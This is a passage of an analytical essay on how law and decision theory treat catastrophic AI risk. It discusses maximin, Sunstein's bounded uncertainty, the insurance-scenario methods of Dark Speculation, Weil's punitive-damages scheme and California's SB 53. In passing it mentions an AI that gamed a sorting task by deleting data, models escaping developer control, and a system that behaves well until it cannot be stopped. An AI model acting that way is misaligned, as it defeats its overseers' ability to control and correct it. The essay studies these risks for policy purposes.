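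Tokson also defends the estimates, arguing that extinction by AI would need several things to go wrong and that each has precedents. Machines beat people at chess and Go. Programmers trained one system to sort data quickly, and it learned to delete the data because that was fastest. Humans and invasive animals have driven many less capable species to extinction. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities.

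These two arguments undermine each other. Maximin is defensible when probabilities are unavailable, but the multiplication works only if they are available. If they are available, regulators should use them, as Sunstein said about any risk with a known range. Tokson also overstates expert agreement when he says that a majority put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more. In the largest survey, which the research group AI Impacts published in January 2024, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave a chance that high, depending on the wording of the question.

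How much the two sides disagree on policy depends on what people would lose under a given measure. Tokson's example was California's SB 1047, a bill to impose basic safety requirements on the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed two weeks after the article appeared. If such requirements impose little burden, they satisfy Rawls's condition that little is lost by being cautious. They may also pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test, which is whether a measure is worth having even if the risk is negligible. Limits on the free release of AI models are a harder case, because many people would lose something real. A ban on more powerful AI fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test and passes Tokson's only if the lost benefits do not count for much.

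### Sunstein on AI

Sunstein's 2024 article takes a position between them. He sees no basis for saying whether the probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent. But he thinks regulators usually know at least a range of values, a situation he calls bounded uncertainty. If a use of AI would cost society $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, for example, banning it would be a mistake, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

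This is break-even analysis again, and it fails when the ranges are wide enough. If the possible costs run from nothing to human extinction, and the possible benefits from nothing to trillions of dollars, comparing them doesn't settle the matter. Maximin gives an answer in such cases, but Sunstein thinks it is often a bad one. If a new technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, maximin would require banning it to avoid the much smaller loss.

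He also argues that a society that faces 20 uncertain catastrophes and applies maximin to each may spend its whole budget on the first one or two, leaving nothing for dangers that are less terrible but 90 per cent likely. Advocates of AI regulation rarely consider this, because they usually discuss one catastrophe at a time.

Sunstein also notes that the examples philosophers once used for maximin, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look "badly out of date". Both seemed to offer modest benefits and a chance of disaster. The people who judged the benefits modest were mistaken, which is a warning for anyone who applies the rule to AI. Yet he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable where catastrophe is a real possibility and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among the examples. He admits that decision theory cannot specify that judgment.

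Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, cite an earlier version of Sunstein's argument and think AI presents a harder problem than Knightian uncertainty, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. They propose a method based on terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks described in great detail, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team invent AI disasters in similar detail and a separate team of underwriters estimate their probabilities and losses.

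Their proposal revives the worst-case analysis that American agencies abandoned in 1986, and it partly answers the complaint that anyone can make a worst case worse. Underwriters who did not write the scenario decide how likely it is, and every detail the writers add should make it less likely. The underwriters would still be guessing, but about a specific scenario, and the method shows which scenarios are far-fetched as well as which have been neglected.

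### Rules for the technology or for its uses

Tokson makes his case more fully in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written with Yonathan Arbel and Albert Lin. They argue that governments should regulate AI technology itself, because rules for separate uses, such as hiring or medicine, don't address the dangers of the underlying systems.

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research organisation in Washington, published the opposite view in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024). It traces the European Union's AI Act to the precautionary principle. The Act sorts AI uses by how risky they appear in advance and requires testing for the riskiest. The paper argues that this approach suited older systems that look for patterns in large data sets but suits language models badly. It proposes regulating specific applications case by case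 instead.

Regulating by application works when harm appears in the application and someone survives to complain, as with a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. It does little about a model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen, or one that escapes its developer's control before anyone has sold it for any purpose. The unpredictability of language models makes it hard to classify them reliably in advance, but unpredictability is also the usual reason for testing a new drug before sale, as the paper explains.

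### A duty under international law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this duty on precaution, which they consider a general principle of international law, and on states' human rights obligation to protect life. In their view, states must act before the size of the risk can be established, because experts agree that it is not zero.

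The weakest step in the argument is the claim about precaution. States have accepted the precautionary principle in many environmental treaties, but international courts have avoided declaring it binding on all states. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, ruling on a dispute over hormones in beef, declined to decide whether it was a general principle of international law. In 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making it customary law. The United States, whose consent would matter most for AI, has long resisted the claim that it is customary law.

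The precautionary principle might require little of a government even if a court accepted it. The Rio version covers only cost-effective measures, so a government could say it had looked for such measures and found none. It could also invoke the right to life against restrictions on AI, on behalf of patients who might benefit from AI medicine. Druzin and colleagues' argument works better against a government that does nothing than against one that has adopted weak rules.

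### Charging for near misses

Wiener had explained why the threat of a lawsuit does not deter a company from risking a disaster whose damages it could not pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed that courts make companies pay for such risks earlier, after smaller accidents. If an AI system caused harm that its developer could pay for, in a way that revealed a risk of something far worse, the court would add punitive damages to cover the larger risk.

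Suppose a flaw in an AI system has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 million of damage, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage, far more than the developer owns. Ordinary damages for the accident give the company an expected cost of $100,000 a year. The disaster adds an expected loss of $100 million a year that nobody could collect. Under Weil's scheme, a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages when the accident happens. Multiplied by the accident's 1 in 100 chance, that comes to $100 million a year, so the company has reason to spend as much on safety as the danger warrants.

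Many companies could not pay $10 billion either, so Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance. Because insurers might have to pay, they would check developers' precautions and charge careless developers more. Weil would also drop the usual requirement that a defendant acted maliciously or recklessly, and make developers of the most dangerous systems liable without proof of fault.

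American constitutional law is an obstacle to the scheme. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be lawful, and those in the example are 1,000 times the compensation. The scheme also needs small accidents that reveal the large danger, and a system that behaved well until it could not be stopped would never produce one. After an accident, the court has to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply to that estimate too. But a doubtful probability is easier to tolerate in a damages award than in a ban, because a mistaken award takes money from a company, while a mistaken ban can deprive everyone of a technology.

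### California's threshold

In September 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor to the bill he had vetoed. It applies to developers of the largest AI models and uses "catastrophic risk" much more broadly than the scholars had.

| Source | What counts as a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Posner, 2004 | A threat to the whole world's population or a very large part of it |
| Sunstein, 2006 | Illustrated with a disaster that kills 200 million people |
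| Phillips-Robins, 2022 | At least tens of millions of deaths |
| Shulman and Thornley, 2023 | At least five billion deaths |
| SB 53, 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from one incident |

The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", which excludes dangers as remote as Posner's strangelets.

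Posner would not have called 51 deaths a catastrophe, and a single plane crash can kill more people. The thresholds for deaths and property damage are also inconsistent. At $7 million a life, 50 deaths come to $350 million, about a third of the property damage that would qualify. Still, a low threshold has a practical advantage for a danger without precedent, because an agency that collects reports of smaller incidents may learn something before a larger one. If it waited for Posner's kind of catastrophe, it would have no cases to study. Weil's scheme needs the same information.

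California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It does not require them to weigh costs against benefits, or to stop if the danger is too great. In both respects it resembles the American worst-case rule of 1978, but it goes further by letting the state fine a large developer that breaks its own published plan. The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.
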